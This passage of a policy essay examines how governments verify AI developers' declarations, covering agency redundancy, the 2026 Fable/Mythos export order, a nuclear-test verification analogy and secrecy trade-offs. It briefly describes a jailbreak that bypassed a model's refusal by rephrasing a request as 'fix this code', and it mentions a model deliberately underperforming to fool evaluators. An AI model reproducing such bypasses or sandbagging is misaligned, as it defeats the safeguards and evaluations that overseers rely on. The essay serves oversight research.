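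Suppose an agency misses 20% of false declarations and wrongly challenges 10% of honest ones. A second agency with the same error rates examines the same declarations independently, and either agency can issue a challenge. A false declaration now escapes only if both miss it:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

The miss rate falls from 20% to 4%. But an honest developer now has to satisfy both agencies, so the rate of false alarms rises from 10% to 19%:

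1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19

If both agencies must agree before the government acts, false alarms fall to 1%, but the agencies together miss 36% of false declarations. This is worse than one agency alone, because a mistake by either agency is enough to let a false declaration through.

A third agency can improve on both rules if it examines only the cases where the first two disagree. The table shows what would happen to 100 declarations, ten of them false, if the third agency had the same error rates.

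| Rule | False declarations caught, out of 10 | Honest declarations challenged, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | 8 | 9 |
| Two agencies, either can challenge | 9.6 | 17.1 |
| Two agencies, both must agree | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| Two agencies, a third settles disagreements | 9.0 | 2.5 |

The third agency would have to examine only about 19 of the 100 declarations. With its help, the government would catch more false declarations than a single agency would, and challenge far fewer honest ones.

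All of this depends on the agencies making their mistakes independently, a condition that Landau himself set. If q is the share of false declarations that each agency misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss the same one is

q² + ρq(1 − q)

With q at 20%, the joint miss rate is 4% when ρ is zero, 12% when ρ is one half, and 20% when ρ is one, where the second agency catches nothing the first misses.

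Agencies that check AI declarations could easily make the same errors. Two offices that both rely on the developer's utilisation figure will both be wrong if the figure is false, and a model that deliberately underperforms may fool both CAISI and the NSA. Chip sales records and electricity readings are less likely to both be wrong, since a developer would have to falsify both.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, raised another objection in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which is about guards at nuclear sites. People may relax when they know someone else is also on watch. If CAISI's staff assume the NSA will catch any dangerous hacking ability, they may test for it less thoroughly, and the 20% miss rate in the example would rise.

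### The contest over Executive Order 14409

The American dispute began with Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at hacking. In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about it, according to the Associated Press article *Trump Pulls Back AI Order over Fears It Could Slow US Technology*. By May the White House had a draft order on testing such models.

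Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) describes the draft order, drawing on reports in Politico and the New York Times. Developers would have volunteered their models to the government 14 to 90 days before public release. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, would have worked with other agencies to design the evaluations. The Treasury would have run a partnership between developers and infrastructure companies, with help from Cairncross's office, CISA and the NSA.

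President Trump called off the signing on 21 May, a few hours before the ceremony. He said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order*, relying on the Washington Post's unnamed sources, reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had pressed him to drop it. Other officials were surprised, because Sacks had earlier told them he could accept the text.

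Trump signed a revised order 12 days later. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the two versions and found only two notable differences. The signed order cut the government's maximum period of access from 90 days to 30, and it added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the Treasury, NSA and CISA must consult. Under the May draft, they would have consulted the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, directly. Now they consult the secretary "through" the director, so NIST's technical advice is formally the secretary's advice. That gives Commerce more weight but makes it easier for a politician to change what the testers say.

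Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger fight. He seems right about who holds power under the order, but the shorter period also leaves a second agency less time to repeat a test or look into a disagreement.

The following week, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. The article's unnamed sources said some officials saw this as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more control over evaluations, while others were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The sources also said the White House had ordered the removal of CAISI's May announcement about its new testing agreements. A White House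 spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said the whole administration was working closely together.

Some secrecy may be justified, since a detailed account of what a model can do could help hackers choose one. But the officials' stated reason was temporary, and it has become less convincing with time. The administration said its testing framework was ready by 1 August, but CAISI was still not publishing in November. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that members of Congress had been asking why since August.

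CAISI kept testing models internally, so the government may still have had two checkers. But outsiders could no longer see whether CAISI and the security agencies disagreed. If no one inside the government heard CAISI's objections either, its tests would add nothing to the NSA's.

This case is weaker evidence that rivalry makes capture by industry more likely. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks could speak to the president directly, and would have had the same access if a single agency had written the order. The rivalry did more visible damage after the signing, when officials in one part of the government silenced testers in another.

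### How the government pulled Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations did thousands of hours of testing before the launch. None of them found a way to break the safeguards broadly.

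Amazon's researchers then found a narrower way around them. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico article that relies on unnamed officials, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House about it on 11 June. A person familiar with Amazon's side said the administration had asked for the company's feedback. On the morning of 12 June, Bessent, Cairncross, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and others met to decide what to do.

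*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites an unnamed source at Anthropic who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, without explaining the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours asking Anthropic to pull Fable. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using the models. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

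BIS issued the order (Hoefer 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*), but does not seem to have made the decision. A Washington Post article in the Spokesman-Review, *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, gives the fullest account of the agencies' positions. Officials from the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA pushed for export controls, while others urged caution. After Amazon's warning, officials decided to ask Trump to authorise the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been largely shut out of the debate over Mythos, and became involved because his department issues such orders. This account comes entirely from unnamed officials, some of whom had reason to make their own side look careful.

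The reason for the order is also in dispute. The same officials said that Anthropic had cleared a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then disclosed that about 50 more already had it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cites a single unnamed source for a suspicion that a China-linked group had used the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes another unnamed official, who blamed the company's response to the warning about Fable. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the name of a partner. Hoefer adds that the letter is not public and that Anthropic says nobody raised the Chinese group with it.

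Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, appears to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's paper. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, she said the researchers gave the models code with known or planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several steps by hand to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris thought this should never have led to an export order.

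Anthropic's account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is slightly less reassuring, because it says that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. It adds that every other model Anthropic tried, including the older Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but CAISI could probably have checked the claim within a day or two by giving the other models the same task. There is no public sign that anyone asked it to before the order went out.

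In Landau's terms, Amazon was an additional checker that found something the official testers had missed or considered harmless, which counts in favour of overlap. The government then acted on Amazon's warning without getting an independent opinion on how serious the problem was. Several departments supported the order, but as far as is known they all relied on Amazon's finding when they judged the safeguards, so their agreement added little to one department's opinion. The Washington Post's sources said the episode united officials who had spent months fighting over Mythos.

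According to Transformer, which relied partly on unnamed sources, CAISI's own tests seem to have had little effect on the order. Ignoring CAISI was more reasonable than it looks if officials were mainly worried about who had access to Mythos, because even a perfect test of the model's abilities could not have settled that. It is much harder to defend if they were worried about Fable's safeguards.

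CAISI had a clearer role in restoring access. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks more harmless coding requests. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of safeguards that the government had treated as a national security threat. But CAISI has not published its view, so the public has only Anthropic's account.

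In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos again (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He lifted the remaining controls four days later, after Anthropic promised to look for security risks and work with the government on future models. TechCentral's *Washington backs down on Anthropic AI export curbs* reports that he kept the right to restore the controls if the company broke its promises.

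Lutnick wrote on social media that his department had worked with Anthropic to approve Fable and "ensure alignment across the US Government", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. If this means that several departments had to be satisfied, one alarm was enough to remove a model but it took general agreement to bring it back. Suppose five departments each have a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model. The chance that at least one objects is

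1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

That may be acceptable for a very dangerous model, but it is hard to justify if the alarm is mistaken. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the affair showed the risks of ad hoc policymaking, according to CyberScoop. A rule requiring a quick second test before or just after an emergency order would have addressed part of his complaint.

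### The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests

It is not yet possible to tell who was right in the 2026 cases, because too much about them is still secret. An argument between American agencies in the 1980s is more useful, because later measurements settled much of it. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States did not ratify it until 1990, but both countries said they would respect the limit from 1976.

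American agencies could not visit the Soviet test sites, so they estimated each explosion's yield, or size, from the strength of the seismic waves that reached distant stations. They could work out how yield related to seismic magnitude in Nevada because they knew the yields of their own tests there. The same formula did not work for the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy, while the older, colder rock under Kazakhstan lets more of it through.

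The seismologist John Murphy published a formula for Nevada in 1981. Frode Ringdal, Peter Marshall and Ralph Alewine published one for Semipalatinsk in 1992. With m as the magnitude and Y as the yield in kilotons, they are

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

For an explosion of magnitude 6.0, the Nevada formula gives

log₁₀ Y = (6.0 − 3.92) / 0.81 ≈ 2.57, so Y ≈ 370 kilotons

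and the Semipalatinsk formula gives

log₁₀ Y = (6.0 − 4.45) / 0.75 ≈ 2.07, so Y ≈ 117 kilotons

The same reading could therefore mean a gross violation or a legal test, depending on the site. By the 1980s nobody in the government used the Nevada formula without a correction, and the argument was about how large the correction should be. An error of only 0.1 in magnitude changes the Semipalatinsk estimate by a factor of about 1.36, enough to make a legal test of 120 kilotons look like a violation at 163.

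In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that several Soviet nuclear tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit, and his administration repeated the finding in later reports. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons for the Energy Department, disagreed. They told Congress that the Soviet Union seemed to be observing a limit, and that their best estimate of that limit was consistent with 150 kilotons. In 1986 the New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that the CIA had adopted a larger correction that lowered its estimates of Soviet test yields by roughly 20%. Some Pentagon officials reportedly objected.

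Congress also had its own advisers. In May 1988 its Office of Technology Assessment concluded in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit.

That summer the two countries ran a Joint Verification Experiment. American scientists measured a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, four weeks after Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. The American team ran a cable down a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the team calculated the explosion's power from the speed of the crushing. This method did not depend on how seismic waves travel through the rock under Kazakhstan.

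The two governments had agreed that each explosion should be between 100 and 150 kilotons. The Soviet explosion had a magnitude of about 6.0, so the worked example applies to it almost exactly. The Nevada formula would have put its yield at more than twice the legal limit. In 1989 the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström found that a seismic estimate corrected for the local rock agreed well with the on-site measurements.

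The experiment strongly supported Livermore and the CIA on the main point, that a large correction was needed. But one explosion could not prove that every earlier Soviet test had been legal. The Semipalatinsk formula is also not a fully independent confirmation, because seismologists had better information about Soviet yields by the time they published it.

The case supports Landau in one respect. Livermore and the CIA had the expertise to disagree with the official finding, and Livermore's scientists could say so publicly to Congress. The mistake would probably have been harder to notice if only one agency had made estimates, perhaps under the Pentagon officials who opposed the larger correction. Even so, the administration kept accusing the Soviet Union for years after the disagreement was known, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency could not settle the disagreement either.

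The dispute also shows the limits of adding more agencies. The agencies used much of the same seismic data and faced the same uncertainty about the rock. Another agency with the same seismograms could have joined the dispute without resolving it, whereas the cable provided a different kind of evidence. For AI, a second office running the same hacking exercises as CAISI would probably help less than one that could examine the developer's training records.

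### What evidence would settle the question

The most direct evidence would come from a trial using deliberately false declarations. Developers could prepare 50 models with known dangerous abilities, hide those abilities, and attach a false declaration to each model. CAISI and the NSA would test the models separately and record their findings before seeing each other's. If each agency missed 20% of the false declarations and their errors were independent, about two of the 50 would get past both agencies, compared with ten if they always missed the same ones. The trial should also include honest declarations, to measure false alarms.

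Such a trial would be expensive, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. The agencies could also learn something from ordinary tests by comparing lists of weaknesses. If one tester finds a weaknesses, another finds b, and c appear on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is

N = ab / c

Suppose CAISI finds 20 weaknesses in a model, UK AISI finds 15, and ten are the same. Multiplying 20 by 15 and dividing by ten gives an estimated total of 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The formula assumes that the testers work independently, and its estimate is too low if both tend to look in the same places. Used on a dozen models, though, it would show whether the second tester usually found much that the first had missed.

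These comparisons would show whether overlap improves detection, but not whether rivalry stops officials from using what the testers find. To find that out, a congressional committee would need the letter of 12 June, CAISI's results on Fable, and a record of who received those results and when. If Bessent and Cairncross had the results and can explain why other evidence outweighed them, the order is poor evidence that rivalry weakens checking. If officials kept CAISI out because they were fighting over its role, rivalry deprived the government of a second opinion, which is supposed to be the main benefit of rivalry.

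## How much can stay secret if declarations are to be checked

The secrecy that makes the American disputes of 2026 hard to judge can also hinder checks on declarations. A state may want to hide how much computing power its armed forces have and which tests its agencies use. Developers protect their models' weights and training methods. Intelligence services conceal how they know things, because they usually lose a source once the target learns of it.

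The same precaution rarely protects all three. Covering a screen hides a developer's code from a visiting inspector, but it doesn't protect a spy agency's source when the agency's report could only have come from one employee.

### Why inspections can make a state less safe

Rival governments could save a lot of money by agreeing to limit their weapons and inspecting each other, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but whatever else they see may help their own government attack. For example, an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how the base is defended.

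In a slightly simplified version of their model, a state keeps to an agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, G is the gain if it does, and k is the cost of trying. τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the agreement, which the cheating side loses if it is caught.

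With S = 20, G = 100 and k = 2, inspections must detect at least a third of unfinished attempts if λ is 10%, and at least seven eighths if λ is 20%. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore require much more intrusive inspections. But if inspections reveal too much, the inspecting side would rather attack than keep the agreement. If a state could safely tolerate inspections that detect at most half of unfinished attempts, an agreement would be possible when λ is 10% but not when it is 20%.

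Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of the trade-off between verification and secrecy. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, and they argue that it feared the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. That was probably one motive among several, since Saddam also wanted Iran to believe he might have such weapons. Coe and Vaynman also find the trade-off in arms talks between the world wars and during the Cold War. This suggests that it is common, but not that it outweighed domestic politics each time.

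The trade-off can also ease. Coe and Vaynman say negotiators considered it severe in the first round of talks on the INF Treaty and mild in the second, which led to inspections. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political change in one country, such as a new leader, can persuade a suspicious rival to risk an agreement with intensive verification.

### Which AI checks reveal too much

The trade-off is worst when the thing to be inspected is small, quick to make, spread over many sites, similar to civilian equipment or close to other secrets. Only the similarity to civilian equipment applies to a large commercial data centre, so counting its chips should be fairly safe. Looking at what the chips are doing is riskier, because the same hardware can serve a bank and an air force on the same day. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the related dilemma of states that want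 to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

Inspecting models is even riskier, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas a nuclear inspector can measure a warhead without acquiring one.

Inside one country, the argument is much weaker. A developer mostly worries that a competitor or a foreign spy will steal what it shows the government, not that CAISI will attack its data centre. Confidentiality rules, good security and compensation for leaks can deal with much of the worry about theft. The worry about attack applies to checks between states, where even a list of addresses is sensitive. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect armed forces to resist letting a rival know where all their chips are. They advise governments to build AI facilities away from secret military equipment,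 so that inspectors can visit later without seeing it.

A state doesn't have to admit inspectors if its rival can check its declarations from outside. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size could still exceed the European threshold in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail. An agreement covering only the largest training runs might work without inspectors, but one with a low threshold would need them.

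### What military exclusions leave out

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a company runs them. A system that also has civilian uses is still covered, so a developer can't escape the Act by also selling its general model to an army. But a model that a defence ministry trains for itself probably falls outside the Act, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. A lawyer could argue otherwise, since the exclusion refers to systems and the compute notification to models.

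South Korea's AI Basic Act has a similar exclusion, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves out national defence. Because of these exclusions, China's military data rules and the European energy exemption for defence data centres, civilian checkers in several places see only part of the computing in their country.

The missing part could be large. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and its defence ministry claims 10% of them. Those 100,000 chips would be enough for the 3 × 10^26 FLOP training run in the earlier example. A regulator could account perfectly for the other 900,000 and still not know whether a run of that size had taken place.

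A narrower exclusion would hide what military chips do but not how many there are. An auditor with a security clearance could count them and give the regulator only the total. The regulator could then subtract that total from the country's known chip purchases and look for chips that nobody has claimed.

### Thresholds and evidence that developers cannot see

The threshold in Executive Order 14409 is classified. The NSA has good reason to hide its exercises, but a developer that can't see the threshold doesn't know whether its model is likely to be covered and can't show that the NSA has applied the threshold wrongly.

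Most of this can be avoided by making the testing system transparent and keeping only the test content secret, as Harack and colleagues recommend. The NSA could publish the kinds of ability it measures and how it calculates scores without publishing any exercises. The administration has so far preferred more secrecy. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the White House and the companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers criticised the strategy as "ad-hoc".

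Intelligence findings are harder to share. If an informant tells an EU member state's spy agency about an undeclared training run, EU law lets the government withhold the information when it believes disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Even if the AI Office receives the report, it can't easily base a fine on it, because the developer has a right to answer the case against it. In 2013 the EU's highest court upheld the annulment of sanctions on the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi because the authorities had not backed their allegations with evidence. The court held that when officials withhold evidence, judges must rely only on the evidence that was disclosed.

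A secret report can start an investigation but will rarely be enough to finish one. The spy agency can write a version that omits the source, and the AI Office can use it to decide which documents to demand. The IAEA worked this way in North Korea, where it used American satellite photographs to decide which sites to ask about. Omitting the source from the report doesn't always protect them. If only five employees knew about the training run, a specific question may be enough to expose the informant.

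### Managed access and the American nuclear exclusion

Managed access is the usual compromise in arms control. Inspectors answer an agreed question, and the host covers what they don't need to see. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists some of the methods for doing this in challenge inspections, and most would work in a data centre. An inspection to check whether a hall contains more chips than the operator declared might go as follows.

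1. The inspectors and the operator agree on the question and on what counts as an answer.
2. The operator removes papers, covers equipment unrelated to the question and logs off the screens.
3. The inspectors choose racks at random, count the chips and read their serial numbers.
4. If the operator refuses access to a rack, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the question another way, for example with purchase records.

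This works well for counting chips but reveals almost nothing about the work they did, because the evidence of that work is in the software the operator has hidden.

The United States has a broader protection under nuclear safeguards. Its Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, lets it exclude the IAEA from activities of "direct national security significance", and the United States decides which activities qualify. Other countries can tolerate this because the United States is a recognised nuclear power and has not promised to go without nuclear weapons. A country that has made that promise can use managed access but gets no such exclusion, because it could use the exclusion to hide a bomb programme.

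The same reasoning applies to AI. A military exclusion does little harm to a rule about testing commercial models before release, but it would ruin an agreement to limit a country's total training compute.

### Civilian staff with security clearances

Sharing secrets with a few people in a civilian body is simpler. The government vets named employees, gives them a secure room and lets them read the classified tests or reports relevant to their work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a civilian regulator, already requires its employees to hold clearances.

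The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies, shows how to divide the work. The Treasury chairs it, and the director of national intelligence must supply a threat analysis but has no vote. Since an appeals court ruled for the Chinese-owned company Ralls in 2014, a company under review has also had the right to see the unclassified evidence against it and reply. If the government handled frontier models this way, NSA would explain what a model's hacking score means, a civilian department would make the decision, and the developer would see as much of the reasoning as possible.

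Vetting for security clearances can take months and usually rules out foreign experts, whom AI testing bodies often want to hire. A cleared official who knows why a declaration is false may also be unable to tell the developer why.

### Sealed records opened by sample

A verifier can check the work that chips did by rerunning segments of the training between saved snapshots, as described earlier, while the developer keeps nearly all its records closed. The developer calculates a hash of each snapshot and gives it to the verifier as training proceeds. A hash is a short string of characters, calculated from a file, that changes completely if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal what the file contains.

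After the run, the verifier picks segments at random. The developer discloses only those, and the verifier confirms that they match the hashes before rerunning them. The developer can't alter the chosen segments without detection, because it had to seal every segment before it knew which ones the verifier would pick.

If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

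1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the segments are false and the verifier checks 60, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. In the example run, 5% is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the European threshold, so a sample of 60 would probably expose a lie of that size. If only 1% of the segments are false, the chance falls to 45%, and the verifier needs to check about 300 to raise it to 95%.

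The number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the run, so dividing the run into shorter segments greatly reduces the work of checking it. If the developer divides the run into 1,000 segments, repeating 60 of them would take 1,000 H100s nearly a year and a half. With 100,000 segments, repeating 60 would take about five days, but the developer must store 100,000 snapshots, which is at least 200 petabytes for a model with a trillion parameters.

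The formula assumes that repeating a false segment always exposes it. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem, because a developer might design data or code to fool a partial rerun. Sampling also can't find a run that the developer never recorded. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes sealing a record of all traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. This would make it harder to leave out work done at a known site, but the method doesn't cover undeclared data centres.

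### Hardware that answers one agreed question

Tests of a model's abilities involve secrets on both sides, since the developer won't hand over its weights and the government won't hand over its exercises. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that both parties build, inspect and guard together. The developer sends in the encrypted model, which the computers check against an earlier seal, and the government sends in the encrypted tests. The only output is the answer to an agreed question, such as whether the model solved more than 20 of 40 hacking exercises.

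A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier copying example contains 16 trillion bits, so no one could use even a thousand answers to smuggle out a useful part of it.

Nuclear scientists have built a much simpler device on this principle. From 2007 Britain and Norway worked together on a box that measured the radiation from a sealed container and showed the inspector only a green or red light, depending on whether the contents met agreed criteria.

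AI tests are harder to trust than a radiation detector because the developer can't see whether the government's secret test really measures hacking ability or always returns a bad result. The two sides could try the test on models whose abilities they already know, which would catch crude tricks but perhaps not clever ones. A pass-or-fail answer would also make testing much less useful, because it wouldn't tell developers what to repair. UK AISI has helped developers fix faults by telling them what it found.

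The tamper-resistant processors mentioned earlier could give each chip similar protection. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), if the sealed enclosure around the chip is used only for verification, it just has to show signs of tampering, so that nobody could open large numbers of them unnoticed. It would need to disable the chip only if it also had to guarantee future behaviour. Governments would probably find an enclosure that can't shut the chip off much easier to accept, especially on chips from a rival country.

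### What works now

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent layers of verification. They drew on 18 expert interviews, but their report is a working paper that had not been peer-reviewed.

| Layer | What the checker could learn | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Detailed traces of the chip's work, for confidential analysis | Some are common already; serious security problems remain |
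| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Suitable devices and methods of analysis still needed |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Physical signs of how hard the chips worked | Could be added to existing chips; analysis unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whatever an employee reports | Could start soon; depends on how loyal accomplices are |
| Interviews with staff | What staff say or contradict | Could start soon; depends on how well they lie |
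| National intelligence | Potentially anything | In use; outsiders can't easily confirm the findings |

The layers that rely on people need the least new technology but are the hardest to measure. The technical layers would protect secrets better, but Baker and colleagues expect determined cheats to get around them until there is much more research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* ranks 20 mechanisms and similarly finds that physical inspection and power monitoring are usable now, while compute meters inside chips and proofs of training are still in research.

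Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They judge that compliance with rules on data centre computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. New devices outside the chip might take only months to design and install, while new chips would take years. These estimates are informed guesses, and nobody has yet built the whole system.

Power meters show what a developer's privacy costs the verifier. A meter reveals little about a model, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work it would miss. The energy an Nvidia A100 chip uses per operation depends on the number format and the data, so a cheat can do the declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saves on something else. Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. As a multiple of that capacity, the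 hidden work can be no more than the smaller of

2.14h + 0.26 (the limit set by energy)

2(1 − h) (the limit set by the chip's free time)

The two are equal when h is 0.42, and the hidden work can then reach 1.16 times the declared capacity. It can exceed the declared capacity because it uses 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. This limit is a theoretical worst case, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that still hid work equal to 0.41 times the declared capacity. When the verifier had the most additional access, including the ability to rerun the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059 times the declared capacity.

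If H100s behaved the same way, a developer could use the 100,000-chip site to hide up to 9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days from a verifier with only a meter, and about 4.6 × 10^25 from one with the most access. The earlier electricity calculation is therefore a fair check if the developer is honest, but a weak one if it is cheating. More access greatly reduces how much can be hidden, although the amount left is still over four times the European threshold.

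Closer measurements can also threaten secrets. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a detector that compares a chip's electric current with the pattern of declared work. The detector noticed undeclared work but gave hidden training and ordinary non-AI computing almost the same scores, so the operator would have to explain each alarm. That would be awkward if the cause was a classified military job. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the regular rhythm that training produces in a whole site's power use. This rhythm is more specific to training, but equipment that suppresses a narrow band of frequencies could remove it.

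### The case for secrecy, and a way to test it

Some secrets deserve protection even if this makes declarations harder to check. A stolen model can't be recalled, a published exercise soon loses its value, and an exposed informant may go to prison. States also won't sign an agreement they think will help an enemy attack them, so insisting on full openness could mean no inspections at all.

But developers overstate the value of much of what they hide from governments. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that most leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical measures of AI progress. They would have companies disclose some new breakthroughs only to the government. The FRONTIER Act similarly requires developers to send the Commerce Department confidential risk reports on models they use internally.

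An agency can usually check a declaration whose details are kept from the public, but often can't if they are kept from the agency itself. Governments also have little reason to hide that a check took place. Even while it keeps its assessments unpublished, CAISI could say which models it had tested and whether it had full access without helping hackers.

Governments could measure how much secrecy weakens checking. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for exercises in which experts try to defeat a verification system, and Baker and colleagues want pilot programmes with companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a dedicated US government project to develop the technology. That project could run such a trial.

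Like the trial proposed earlier for comparing agencies, this trial would use deliberately false declarations. They would make up 50 of 100 declarations about real training runs. One team would check the declarations with full access to the site, the logs and the models. A second team would have only meters, sealed records and yes-or-no answers from secure hardware. A third team, playing a foreign intelligence service, would receive everything the second team saw and try to work out secrets that the developer had planted, such as a training method or a customer's name.

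If the restricted team caught nearly as many false declarations as the open one, and the spies learned little, developers would have little justification for refusing checks. If it caught far fewer, governments would have to choose between wider access and weaker verification. One trial might not be enough to tell. If one team caught 45 of 50 false declarations and the other caught 40, the gap would be ten percentage points, with a standard error of about seven.

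A trial at a commercial site would show little about how to protect military secrets, so two allies would have to repeat it at a defence data centre. In a similar exercise in 2009, Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state and British experts played the inspectors.
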